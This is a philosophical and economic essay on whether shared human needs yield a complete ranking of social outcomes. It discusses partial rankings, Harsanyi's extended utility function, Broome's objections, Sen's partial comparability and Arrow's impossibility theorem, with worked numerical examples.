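A ranking that requires all admissible rankings to agree is always transitive, because each of them is. Weaker requirements don't guarantee this. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) imagines a jury whose members rank people's well-being, and points out that requiring only two-thirds of the jurors to agree could produce a cycle. But under unanimity, a single eccentric ranking can leave a pair of worlds unranked, so the result depends largely on which rankings count as admissible.

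In a later version of their paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) consider rankings of lists of scores that are transitive, respect dominance and have no sudden jumps. They add a condition called independence, under which mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportions doesn't change how the two compare. They prove that for any ranking that meets these conditions, there is a set of lists of weights such that one option ranks at least as high as another exactly when every list in the set gives it at least as high a weighted total. The ranking is complete when the set contains only one list. So if two people accept the conditions and agree on everyone's scores, any remaining disagreement about the ranking is about which weights are admissible. Independence is the condition most open to doubt, because it rules out exchange rates that change as a good becomes scarce,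 and a hungry person values a meal more than someone who has just eaten does.

Miyagishima and Yoshida have a related result about inequality that doesn't assume the ranking is complete. They assume that a world is better if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off, and that moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without making them swap places, doesn't make a world worse. They also assume that people who are equally well off in both worlds don't affect the comparison, and that the ranking meets a continuity requirement. Under these conditions, there must be a set of functions such that one world ranks at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a total. Each function adds up a contribution from every person, and the contributions grow more slowly as people become better off.

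For example, suppose two people have well-being of 1 and 9 in one world and 4 and 6 in another. The totals are the same and the second world is more equal, so no function of this kind ranks it lower. If the second world has 4 and 5 instead, its total is 9 rather than 10, so somebody who adds up well-being prefers the first world. Somebody who adds up square roots gets 4 for the first world and about 4.24 for the second, and prefers the second. A society that contains both of these evaluators has no shared ranking of the two worlds.

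The result also helps rank the three worlds of ten people from the previous section, where each rule raised every person's shortfall to a power *p*. The condition about moving well-being to the worse off excludes any *p* below 1. Under every remaining rule, the world in which two people are 60 points short is worse than both of the others. Whether it is better for ten people to be 10 points short or for two people to be 40 points short still depends on how strong the concern for the worse off is.

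### Completing a partial ranking

A partial ranking of possible worlds, however full, does not determine how to rank the pairs it leaves unranked. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial ranking can be extended to a complete one without reversing any of its comparisons. Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller showed in 1941 that a partial ranking consists of exactly the comparisons that all its complete extensions share. So if two worlds are unranked, some complete extensions put the first one higher and others put the second one higher.

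Suppose there are three possible levels of food and three of safety, which makes nine worlds. Dominance ranks 27 of the 36 pairs of worlds. This leaves only 42 of the 362,880 ways to order the nine worlds without ties, but either world could still rank higher in each of the other nine pairs. With four levels of each good, there are sixteen worlds, and dominance leaves 24,024 possible orders without ties.

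If the argument from shared needs concludes only that some complete ranking is consistent with everything our needs settle, its conclusion is true but trivial, because it would hold even if our needs settled almost nothing. To be interesting, the argument has to conclude that one particular complete ranking is correct.

A defender could add a principle for choosing among the remaining sets of weights. Published indices usually weight their dimensions equally. Foster and colleagues report that users of equal weights generally admit that the dimensions probably differ in importance, but defend equal weights as the option likely to cause the least disagreement. Avoiding disagreement may be a good reason to publish such an index, but it is not much of a reason to think that a year of schooling and a year of life really have the relative value that the index gives them.

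### One person's gain and another's loss

So far the exchange rates have been between goods, but when one person gains and another loses, we also need to know how much a unit of one person's well-being counts against a unit of the other's. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) starts from the point that earlier economists had considered only two possibilities. Some, like Alfred Marshall, treated people's welfare as fully comparable, and others, like Robbins, treated it as not comparable at all. Sen thought many ordinary judgments need something in between.

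He multiplies each person's gains and losses by a weight and adds up the results. If welfare is fully comparable, only one set of relative weights is admissible, and every pair of worlds is ranked. If it isn't comparable at all, every set of positive weights is admissible, so one world is better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. If it is partly comparable, only some sets of weights are admissible, and one world is better than another if moving to it gives a positive total under all of them.

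In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) illustrates this with the burning of Rome. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't compare everyone's welfare exactly. Suppose Nero gains 1 unit and 1,000 Romans lose 1 unit each. The fire makes things worse unless a unit of Nero's welfare counts for at least 1,000 times as much as a unit of theirs. Even if we know very little about how intensely Nero enjoyed things, few people would accept such a weight.

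Smaller cases are harder to rank. Suppose one person gains 3 units and two people lose 1 unit each, and a unit for the gainer may count for anything from half to twice as much as a unit for either loser. At the lowest weight the gain is worth 1.5, less than the loss of 2. At the highest it is worth 6, so the two worlds are unranked. If the gain were 5 units, it would be worth at least 2.5, and the change would be an improvement at every weight in the range.

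Sen thinks that fairly limited comparability is often enough for making social decisions. He also cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could hardly understand other people's minds at all without comparing them with our own. (Kenneth Arrow left such comparisons out of the framework for his famous impossibility theorem about combining people's preferences.)

Adding up weighted gains requires welfare to come in units, but Pivato's model does not. He compares people with different kinds of minds in different circumstances, and these comparisons form a partial ranking. The ranking must respect each person's own preferences. Also, for any person's situation, there must be some situation in which somebody else would clearly be better off than that person, and some situation in which they would clearly be worse off.

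Pivato borrows an example from Harsanyi in which you have a spare ticket to a Chopin concert. Isolde is a pianist who has complained for months that she couldn't get one. Jack doesn't like classical music but would rather go out than stay at home. Isolde with the ticket is better off than Jack would be with it, and Jack without the ticket is better off than Isolde would be without it. So we can match each person in the world where Isolde gets the ticket with someone worse off in the world where Jack gets it. We can therefore conclude that giving the ticket to Isolde is better without measuring anyone's pleasure.

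Matching people like this makes dominance much less demanding. Suppose ten people have one need, their levels are random, and we can compare any two of those levels. If one world must be better for each person by name, the probability that we can rank two worlds is 1/512. If we may match people in whichever way works best, it is 2/11, or about 18%. For *n* people it is 2/(*n* + 1), which is still very small in a large population. Common biology helps a good deal here, since matching works best when we can measure how well fed or how ill two people are on the same scale.

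Matching can't rank every pair of worlds that many people would like it to. Pivato gives an example in which a wealthy 51% of the population each give up a pittance so that a destitute 49% can each gain a fortune. There aren't enough winners to match with all the losers, so matching leaves the two worlds unranked, although almost any rule that compared the sizes of the gains and losses would favour the change.

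Pivato also considers an approximate form of egalitarianism, on which a change is an improvement if everyone afterwards is clearly at least as well off as somebody was before. Suppose two people are dividing 10 units of well-being, and our comparisons between them could be wrong by up to 2 units. If we reject only divisions that could be improved for one person without making the other worse off, every division from 10–0 to 0–10 remains. His rule narrows these to the divisions between 6–4 and 4–6. This result depends on egalitarianism as well as on rough comparisons, and two people can agree about human needs without both accepting egalitarianism.

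Pivato leaves open whether two worlds go unranked because we don't know the complete ranking or because there is no fact about how they compare. He compares the second possibility to special relativity, in which some events happen neither before nor after each other.

His 2009 model does assume that each person can rank their own circumstances completely. Evidence from the Netherlands makes this doubtful. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with lives that had perfect health and perfect social relations but less income. The income in the alternative went up or down depending on the previous answer, and the questions stopped after ten comparisons or a "Don't know". About 26% answered "Don't know" at some point. They tended to take longer over that question,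 which suggests they were thinking about it. They were also more likely than others to say the questions were unclear, so some of them may have been confused rather than unable to rank the two lives.

Each person's answers give a range of incomes that, together with perfect health and social relations, might be as good as their present life. Burone and Decancq could rank about 88% of pairs of people without deciding where in these ranges the true values lay. To rank the rest, they had to choose how much weight to give the top of each range relative to the bottom. Suppose one person's range is €600 to €1,600 a month and another's is €900 to €1,000. The first person ranks as worse off if the top gets less than a third of the weight, and better off if it gets more.

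Burone and Decancq prove that their conditions leave this weight open, and the choice of weight greatly affects who counts as badly off. Fewer than half of the people in the poorest tenth when ranked by the bottom of their ranges were also in the poorest tenth when ranked by the top. About 65% of the poorest tenth ranked by the bottom had answered "Don't know", compared with 20% of the poorest tenth ranked by the top. A government that wants to help the worst off therefore has to choose a weight to identify them, and neither the data nor the respondents' own preferences determine that choice.

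### Above a floor of needs

Needs are good at settling comparisons between worlds, but ranking only the worlds that meet everyone's basic needs leaves out the comparisons that people find easiest.

Suppose 60 of 100 possible worlds fall below the floor and 40 meet it. The 100 worlds form 4,950 pairs. In 2,400 of these, one world meets the floor and the other doesn't, and people who put needs first will rank all 2,400 the same way. Another 1,770 pairs contain two worlds below the floor. The remaining 780 contain two worlds that meet it, and the floor provides no basis for ranking them. A society that can meet everyone's basic needs and has resolved to do so has only those 780 comparisons left to make.

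Dominance may also rank a smaller share of the surviving pairs. If needs were independent, excluding low scores on each need would leave the remaining scores independent, and dominance would rank the same share as before. But in real data, needs are correlated largely because very poor countries do badly on all of them, so excluding those countries removes much of the correlation. In the 2004 Human Development Index, dominance ranked 69.8% of all pairs of countries but only 4 of the 45 pairs among the top ten. Requiring every weight to be at least a quarter raised this to only 21.

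The top ten exaggerate the effect somewhat, because Foster and colleagues picked them by their overall scores. A country that does poorly on health can be in that group only if it does very well on something else, which makes tradeoffs among its members more common. Selecting countries that met a minimum on each dimension would probably leave more pairs that dominance can rank. Dominance still could not rank Ireland and Canada. People in both countries were mostly well fed and long-lived, and the countries' order depended on how much schooling and income a few more years of life were worth.

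## The argument that one human nature gives one scale of well-being

The strongest argument that human nature yields a complete ranking comes from John Harsanyi. He thought that the same psychological laws determine how well off any person would be in any situation, even though people want different things. If we knew those laws, we could put every possible life on one scale and compare any two worlds by comparing the lives in them. This could settle comparisons like the one between Ireland and Canada.

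### One function for everybody

It seemed obvious that Isolde, the pianist, would get more from the spare concert ticket than Jack, who doesn't like classical music. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks how we can judge this, since we can't feel anyone else's enjoyment. The comparison would be easy if everyone had the same *utility function*, a rule that gives each situation a number for how well off a person is in it. I could then judge how well off you would be with the ticket by asking how well off I would be with it. But people have different tastes, as Isolde and Jack do.

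Harsanyi deals with these differences by including them in the function. A person's well-being is V(A, R), where A is the person's position, or all the economic and other resources available to them. R lists the psychological traits, resulting from genes, education and experience, that explain why this person reacts differently from other people. V, which Harsanyi calls an *extended utility function*, represents the psychological laws that determine how well off someone with those traits is in that position. Since R already contains everything that makes people react differently, V must be the same for everyone.

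Nutritionists do something similar when they use one formula to estimate how many calories people of different ages and weights need. The formula is the same for everybody, but the answers differ. So it is no objection to Harsanyi that Ann and Ben disagree about safety and freedom. Suppose we knew V, and it gave them these scores in their two countries:

| Person | Country with powerful police | Country with warrants |
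|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70 | 60 |
| Ben | 50 | 75 |

Ann is still better off with the powerful police, and Ben with the warrants. But we can now say that Ben would gain 25 from moving to the country with warrants, while Ann would lose only 10, so that country has the higher total, 135 to 120. Ann and Ben don't have to agree on how much freedom a point of safety is worth, because each person's own rate is among the traits in R.

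Utilitarians, who rank worlds by total or average well-being, need to compare gains and losses like these. Rawls's rule of doing the best we can for the worst off requires only comparisons of levels. It also favours the country with warrants, since the worse-off person has 60 there and 50 in the other country. Harsanyi argues that if we can measure gains within each person's life, we can compare gains between people by comparing their levels. If Ann at two points in her life is exactly as well off as Ben at two points in his, then the gain from the lower point to the higher one is the same for both.

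The claim that V is the same for everyone depends less on human biology than it may seem. R takes genes into account, so we could describe a Martian's psychology in R and use the same V for Martians. Shared biology matters because it limits how much R varies from person to person, which makes it easier for people to estimate how well off others are.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi used these comparisons to rank whole societies. He pointed out that a millionaire who prefers capitalism because it made him rich is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, the millionaire should ask which society he would choose if he had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Harsanyi published this idea in 1953, and Rawls later made a similar one famous as the "veil of ignorance".

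The person making this choice, the *impartial observer*, imagines taking on other people's tastes along with their circumstances. An observer who takes Ben's place will care about freedom as much as Ben does. One option is at least as good for Ben as another exactly when an observer who had to take Ben's place, with Ben's tastes, would like it at least as much. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) call this requirement the Principle of Acceptance in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

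The observer can use lotteries to measure how good a life is. The best possible life scores 100 and the worst scores 0. Ann's life in the country with the powerful police scores 70 if the observer would be equally willing to live it for certain or to take a 70% chance of the best life and a 30% chance of the worst. Ben's life there scores 50 by the same test. An even chance of being Ann or Ben in that country therefore scores 60. In the country with warrants, an even chance scores 67.5, so the observer chooses that country.

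Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that an observer who follows the standard rules for choosing under risk must always average in this way. This was one of Harsanyi's arguments for utilitarianism. (Another, his aggregation theorem, does without the observer.)

Completeness is one of those standard rules. Harsanyi assumes that the observer can rank any two options, and the Principle of Acceptance extends this assumption to everyone whose place the observer might take. A person who can't rank a legal career against a musical one doesn't satisfy it, and the Dutch adults who answered "Don't know" to Burone and Decancq may not have satisfied it either. So the theorem describes the form a complete ranking would take but gives no reason to think that there is one. That reason has to come from V. If psychological laws give every life a number on a common scale, any two lives can be ranked.

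### Shared desires and different priorities

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi thinks people everywhere have much the same basic desires, though these vary in intensity. His list includes comfort, security, health, freedom to control one's own life, suitable work, love and friendship, children, knowledge, beauty and worthwhile accomplishments. He attributes the similarity to our common human nature and our common biological and psychological needs.

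But Harsanyi doesn't think this gives people the same preferences. A desire is a favourable attitude to one thing, whereas a preference ranks one thing above another. Two people may both want a good job and a happy family and still divide their time between the two very differently. He thinks people could differ even in their *informed preferences*, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. Correct information is the same for everyone, so any remaining differences must come from people's innate drives, their experiences and the social influences on them. He thinks the differences in innate drives are probably small, but the differences in experiences and social influences can be large.

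Harsanyi also argues that we can't work out people's preferences from their desires. Suppose a heavy smoker wants to quit but also wants to go on smoking. His craving may be more intense, and he may act on it, but after careful thought he would still rather quit. We could call the desire to quit "stronger" because he would choose to satisfy it, but to know this we must already know his preference. In the same way, we could know that Ann and Ben both strongly desire safety and freedom without knowing which country either of them prefers.

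Harsanyi's dispute with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon raises the same problem. In Harsanyi's account, Scanlon thinks that a person's well-being depends on *substantive goods*, such as friendship and knowledge, and that people desire these things because they are good. Harsanyi thinks this is the wrong way round. Friendship is valuable to us because we are social creatures, and it would have no value in itself for solitary creatures who couldn't enjoy each other's company. He adds that Scanlon's theory gives us no way to compare two people who have different assortments of goods, because it doesn't specify which assortment is more valuable, which one a rational person would prefer, or how much the person's own attitudes should matter.

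This objection applies equally to a list of shared needs. Even if we know that everybody needs food, safety, health and company, we still don't know whether a safe but lonely life is better than a dangerous but sociable one. Harsanyi's theory of why things are good for us doesn't help here. Our social nature may explain why friendship is on the list, but not how much safety it is worth giving up for a friendship.

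Scanlon could reply that a list of goods can rank some lives by dominance and leave other pairs unranked. That reply is reasonable, but anyone who holds that shared needs give a complete ranking can't give it.

Harsanyi avoids his own objection by letting each person's informed preferences rank the assortments. In one example, Peter, a gifted young man, could become a mathematician or a historian, and chooses history. Harsanyi thinks an outsider can say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his chances of getting a job, but not that he is wrong because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable. So the exchange rates come from Peter's own attitudes, and someone with the same needs and information could have chosen mathematics. Only V could put Peter's well-being and that person's on a common scale.

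### Causes of preference and objects of preference

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that even if psychologists discovered a law describing exactly how people's traits determine their preferences, we still couldn't use it to compare one person's well-being with another's. A law about what causes preferences may be the same for everybody even if there is no preference that everybody shares.

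Broome illustrates this with a person who comes to care more about comfort, and less about excitement, with age. We can represent the person's preferences by the function

(t/100) × log c + (1 − t/100) × log e

where *t* is the person's age, *c* is the amount of comfort and *e* is the amount of excitement. Suppose *c* is 100 and *e* is 10, so that their logarithms to base ten are 2 and 1. The function gives 1.2 at age 20 and 1.8 at age 80. This might suggest that the person is better off at 80, or would like to be older. But if we divide the whole function by t/100, we get another function that represents exactly the same preferences between comfort and excitement at every age. It gives 6 at age 20 and 2.25 at age 80. Neither function can tell us which age is better, because age is only a cause of the preferences they represent.

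The traits in R are causes in the same way. We can multiply all of Ann's scores by three without changing anything she prefers, even among lotteries. Her scores become 210 and 180, while Ben's are still 50 and 75. The country with the powerful police now has the higher total, 260 to 255. A single function for everyone could also produce the new scores, by multiplying V by three for anybody with Ann's traits. So even if we knew exactly how people come to prefer what they do, we could not tell from that which country is better.

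We could choose between the two sets of scores using a preference about whole lives, including the traits of the people who live them. Economists call this an *extended preference*. The impartial observer has one, since the observer compares being Ann with being Ben. But observers with different extended preferences can rank the countries differently, so Harsanyi needs a reason to think they would agree.

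Broome doubts that they would. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's tastes and pay, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's tastes and pay. This is because he cares about adding to knowledge, though he knows he would care less about it if he were a financial adviser. He expects that a financial adviser would have the opposite preference. His career helped to cause his values, but he still relies on those values when he compares the two lives.

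Broome finds a second and better argument in Harsanyi's work. If I took on every one of Ann's traits, nothing of my own personality would be left. Ann's life would therefore be exactly as good for me as it is for Ann, and the same is true for you. So if her life is better than Ben's, it would be better for anyone. If rational and well-informed people always prefer what would be better for them, they must all have the same preference between being Ann and being Ben.

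Broome accepts this argument except for the assumption about what people prefer. He values knowledge and the financial adviser values an expensive way of life, and he doubts that either is irrational, ill informed or objectively wrong. Life contains different kinds of goods, and he thinks no objective scale completely ranks amounts of one against amounts of another. He is sure some lives are better than others, but doubts that every pair can be ranked.

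A defender of Harsanyi could reply that V measures a real quantity, such as happiness. We can't triple Ann's happiness by changing how we write it down, any more than we can triple her height. Broome agrees that anyone who thinks the goodness of a life consists in one such thing will also accept a complete ranking of lives. This is probably the best defense of a single scale, but Harsanyi can't use it, because he rejects the theory that only happiness matters. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he argues that people want real achievements and real friends, not just the pleasant illusion of having them. He measures well-being by how far a person's life satisfies their informed preferences, and it is hard to see what would make "70% satisfied" mean the same for Ann as for Ben.

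In *Extended preferences* (Broome 1998), Broome treats the failure to derive comparisons between people from preferences as a reason to reject the view that preferences are our only source of information about well-being. He doesn't conclude that such comparisons are impossible. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, think extended preferences make more sense than other philosophers have supposed, but still don't find them a promising basis for comparing people's well-being.

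### Assuming that people are alike

Harsanyi would probably say that tripling Ann's scores is arbitrary. His *similarity postulate* is that, after allowing for differences in taste, education and so on, we should assume that other people's basic psychological reactions are much the same as our own. He admits that no observation can test this, because nobody has direct access to another person's feelings, but he thinks we need the same assumption to believe that other people have feelings at all. He considers it illogical to accept that other people enjoy a good dinner but refuse to assume that they enjoy it about as much as we do, after allowing for differences in taste, health and appetite.

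This is a good answer to someone who thinks that Ann might secretly feel everything three times as intensely as a person who is like her in every observable way. It helps less in comparing Ann with Ben, who have different traits. The function that triples the scores of everybody with Ann's traits still treats people with the same traits alike. To rule it out, we would have to know how much to allow for the differences between Ann and Ben, which we can't learn from the postulate.

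Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, questions the postulate even for people who behave identically. Harsanyi defends it on the grounds that we shouldn't invent hidden differences. Rossi points out that we could also take no position on whether two people's preferences are equally strong. We can explain what each person does by how strongly they prefer some things to others, without comparing those strengths between people. A theory that leaves out this comparison is at least as simple and explains their behaviour equally well.

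Rossi discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which two children have to share a can of soup. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while his sister Eve mildly prefers tomato, and they agree to have the chowder. They seem to be comparing how strongly each feels. Rossi suggests that the real basis of such comparisons may be that they help people reach a fair result. If so, the children can reasonably open the chowder even if there is no further fact about whose preference is stronger.

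Some philosophers have looked to evolution for a reason to think that people's feelings are alike. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, quotes Alvin Goldman's hypothesis that natural selection has made us "a population of hyper-similar individuals". Human livers, for example, all work in broadly the same way because we inherited them from common ancestors and natural selection favoured the ones that worked well. If whatever we use to evaluate our lives evolved in the same way, one person's strong preference should be much like another's.

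Schulz thinks this argument fails as it stands, because human minds depend far more than livers do on what people learn from their culture. Even within the same species, one person may see most situations as only slightly better or worse than having modest food and shelter, while for another even small changes matter enormously. After considering how genes, culture and technology evolve together, Schulz concludes that comparisons between people may well be possible *sometimes*. He also thinks felt pleasure may be easier to compare than people's evaluations of their whole lives, since people can value something highly even when it is painful. A complete ranking would need comparisons that always work, for everything that matters to people.

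### Judges with different rankings

Harsanyi admits that our understanding of psychological laws is still very far from sufficient for comparing two people's satisfaction. In the meantime, he thinks we should compare them by imagining each person's life from the inside and setting aside our own attitudes as far as we can. He likens this to a historian with strong political views who tries to write fairly about the past. The historian will never be free of bias, but can come reasonably close.

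His example of Socrates and a fool shows how difficult this can be. Harsanyi says Socrates can't compare the fool's satisfaction with his own unless he sympathetically understands the fool's values. But he says Socrates should also keep those values' "obvious limitations" in sight. Two careful judges could disagree about how much those limitations matter. Harsanyi accepts that judges may reach somewhat different conclusions, but expects them to be close most of the time.

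Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, sees no particular reason to think that judges will have identical extended preferences, and also rejects Harsanyi's way of forming them. He imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, comparing a life Cleopatra might have led with one Shakespeare might have led. Harsanyi would have her ask which of the two she would rather be. But arguably nobody born in 1980 could have been born in the first century BC, so Sue would be stating a preference between two impossibilities. She could treat the lives as stories, but people often prefer stories they wouldn't want to live through. Even if she could imagine being Shakespeare, she might prefer his life for moral reasons unrelated to how well it went for him.

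Adler proposes replacing empathy (imagining oneself as somebody else) with sympathy (caring about that person). Sue can stay who she is and ask which life she would prefer out of concern for the person living it. This seems closer to what parents do when they ask which of two children is having a harder time, and it avoids the problem about Sue's birth.

Adler bases comparisons on many sympathetic judges, whose rankings may still differ, and he allows the resulting ranking of lives to be incomplete. Suppose one judge accepts the original scores for Ann and Ben, while another thinks that Ann's gains and losses matter three times as much. When they total the scores, the first judge ranks the country with warrants higher, and the second ranks the one with powerful police higher. If a ranking requires the judges to be unanimous, the two countries are unranked, as they would be under Sen's partial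 comparability. Adler's theory therefore makes comparisons between people more plausible by giving up the single ranking that Harsanyi wanted.

### Standards that a society supplies

In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) gives a different explanation of how people come to compare one another's gains. He thinks evolution gave humans a shared procedure for dividing things fairly, but that cultures supply the standards of comparison it uses.

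In Binmore's account, fairness began with families sharing food. Biologists expect animals to care about relatives in proportion to the genes they share, so a person would care about a full cousin one eighth as much as about themselves. He guesses that we are born with some ability to judge these degrees of relationship and use them to compare our relatives' gains with our own. When people began to cooperate with strangers, they treated them as if they were relatives, but biology didn't determine how close a relative a stranger should count as, so each society had to decide.

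Suppose Adam and Eve can produce 12 units of benefit together and divide them however they like. Binmore's rule is that their gains should be equal after each is divided by a number for that person's social worth. In a society that gives both of them a worth of 1, they get 6 each. In a society that gives Adam a worth of 2 and Eve a worth of 1, Adam gets 8 and Eve gets 4. People in both societies follow the same inherited rule and can call the result fair. Binmore mentions the poor relation at an eighteenth-century dinner table, who was expected to take less of a favourite dish than the other guests.

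If this is right, each society could have an exact rate for comparing its members' gains, and two societies of people with the same biology could have different rates. The rates may also change within one society. Binmore expects that, in a fixed context, social evolution will adjust them until the fair division matches the one Adam and Eve would have reached by bargaining with the power they had.

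Harsanyi could reply that Binmore has explained how people divide things, not how well off they are. An eighteenth-century host might have thought that a poor relation deserved less of the dish while knowing that the relation was the hungriest person at the table. The reply is convincing about hunger. But it assumes that there is a correct scale independent of the one a society uses, and Binmore wants to explain fairness without one. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore 2009), he agrees with Harsanyi that rational ethics would have little substance if we couldn't compare people's utilities at all. However, only Harsanyi thinks that psychological laws make one set of comparisons correct.

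### Errors and hard cases

Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V, so we have to rely on rough estimates. He expects us to make serious mistakes, especially about people whose culture and social background are very different from ours. But he argues that a judgment can easily be mistaken without being meaningless. Before thermometers, two doctors might have disagreed about which patient had the higher fever, but one of them would still have been right.

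This is a good reply to Robbins's doubts about comparing people at all, but it doesn't answer Broome's objection, which would remain even if we knew exactly what everyone preferred and why. The doctors could be mistaken because each patient had a definite temperature, but it is disputed whether Ann and Ben have definite positions on a common scale.

Harsanyi also thinks we can't make moral decisions responsibly without these comparisons. A parent with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide which member of the family needs it most, and can't let everyone go hungry because of philosophical doubts. This is true, but the parent would also have to give the nut to someone if two of the children were equally hungry, or if there were no fact about which was hungrier, so having to choose doesn't show that one choice is better.

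Harsanyi himself thinks some comparisons may be impossible. He imagines people who say they greatly enjoy a very esoteric kind of abstract art. He has tried his best to understand it, but it doesn't appeal to him, and he may have no way to decide whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. But he thinks philosophers have greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing the ordinary pleasures and calamities of human life, and he says very few personal or political decisions depend on the hard cases.

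Harsanyi is right that we can usually tell that a starving person is worse off than a well-fed one, whatever we think of abstract art. But the hard cases may be more common in politics than he suggests. A city choosing between a small clinic and a gallery of abstract art has to weigh ordinary pains against an enjoyment some of its citizens can't understand. If the clinic would save hundreds of lives, it is better on any plausible estimate of what the gallery is worth to the people who love it. If it would only shorten the wait for treatment of minor injuries, the choice could depend on the comparison that Harsanyi thought might be impossible.

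## Combining rankings when everyone has the same needs

Harsanyi wanted a common scale of well-being so that he could add up people's gains and losses. People might instead combine their rankings, as voters do in an election, which doesn't require measuring anyone's well-being. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of doing this has a serious flaw if people can rank the options in any order. But among people with the same needs, nobody ranks a country in famine above the same country with enough food. Shared needs might rule out enough rankings that Arrow's theorem no longer applies.

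### Arrow's theorem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow's question was which procedures can turn people's preferences into one collective ordering from better to worse. He considered rules that take a complete ranking from each person and produce one complete ranking for the group. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, list the conditions he wanted such a rule to meet:

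1. The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. If everybody ranks x above y, so does the group. Economists call this the weak Pareto condition.
3. How the group ranks x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y, and not on what anyone thinks of a third option. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
4. Nobody is a *dictator*, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group always adopts, whatever everyone else prefers.

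Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people greater than one. If a rule for combining people's exchange rates always returned Ann's, she would be a dictator in Arrow's sense, even if she had no power and didn't know the rule existed.

### Three people who want more of everything

Suppose we score three worlds on food, safety and freedom, in that order. World A gets (3, 2, 1), B gets (1, 3, 2) and C gets (2, 1, 3). Farah, Sam and Lee each want more of all three goods, but Farah cares most about food, Sam about safety and Lee about freedom. Farah's weights for the three goods are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so A is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.5 to her. Sam's weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and Lee's are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6.

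| Person | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | A, C, B |
| Sam | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 | B, A, C |
| Lee | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | C, B, A |

Farah and Sam prefer A to C, Farah and Lee prefer C to B, and Sam and Lee prefer B to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, so they don't give a ranking. Whichever world the group picks, two of the three people would prefer another one. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, traces this problem to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

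They still agree about a lot. A world that scores (1, 1, 1) is worth 1 to each of them, so all three put it below A, B and C. They would also all put (3, 3, 3) at the top, but the cycle among A, B and C remains.

The cycle doesn't require unusual weights either. If a person's weights add up to 1, they prefer A to B exactly when they give food more than a third of the weight, B to C when they give safety more than a third, and C to A when they give freedom more than a third. So the same cycle appears in any country where each person gives exactly one need more than a third and fewer than half the people favour the same need. If people's weights were spread evenly over every possible combination, five people in nine would give any particular need less than a third, so a large population would have the same cycle as Farah, Sam and Lee.

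Another method, the Borda count, gives two points to each person's favourite and one to their second choice. A, B and C then tie with three points each, which is at least a complete ranking. But suppose Farah comes to care more about freedom, and her weights become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. She now prefers C to A, though she still prefers A to B. A loses a point and falls below B, even though nobody has changed their preference between A and B. The Borda count therefore fails the independence condition.

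Arrow's proof covers every other method too, and one of its main steps uses rankings like these. If the group always adopts a preference that Farah and Lee share, it ranks C above B, because they both do. The group also has to compare A with C. If it ranks A at least as high as C, then by transitivity it ranks A above B, which only Farah does. If it ranks C above A, it sides with Lee alone. Either way, one person prevails against the other two. By independence, that person will prevail on the same pair whenever people divide over it in the same way, and a further argument extends this to every pair.

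If the group always adopts the preferences shared by some set of two or more people, it must also do so for some smaller set within it. Under the Pareto condition, the group always adopts preferences that everyone shares, so we can start with everyone and repeat this step until only one person, the dictator, remains.

This argument still holds for A, B and C when people want more of everything, because none of the three dominates another. Equal weights make all three tie, and small changes from equal weights produce each of the other twelve possible complete rankings.

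The problem remains even if biology makes people's weights very similar. Suppose Farah's weights are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, Sam's are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.33, and Lee's are 0.33, 0.31 and 0.36. Each person still gives only one need more than a third of the weight, so the majorities are the same as before. Much less is at stake, since Farah now values A at 2.05 and B at 1.97. Shared biology could make such disagreements so small that few people would care about them, but a complete ranking still has to settle them.

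### Single-peaked preferences

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply under some restrictions on people's rankings. Duncan Black published the best-known one in 1948. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as amounts to spend on the police. A person's preferences are *single-peaked* if they have one favorite amount and like other amounts less and less in either direction from it. Black showed that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked and the number of people is odd, majority rule produces a complete ranking.

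The median of people's favourite amounts ranks first. If Farah, Sam and Lee would like to spend 2, 5 and 9 million, then 5 million wins, because Sam and Lee prefer it to any lower amount, and Farah and Sam prefer it to any higher one.

This works because nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one of three options last. In the cycle, Farah ranks B last, Sam ranks C last and Lee ranks A last, so we can't put the three worlds in a line that makes everyone's preferences single-peaked.

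Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, describe a more general condition that Sen discovered. Among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. If people's rankings meet this condition and contain no ties, majority rule doesn't produce cycles. Because people agree about famine, nobody ranks (1, 1, 1) first among A, B and (1, 1, 1), so majorities can't cycle over those three worlds. But A, B and C each come first for one person, second for another and last for the third, so their rankings fail Sen's condition.

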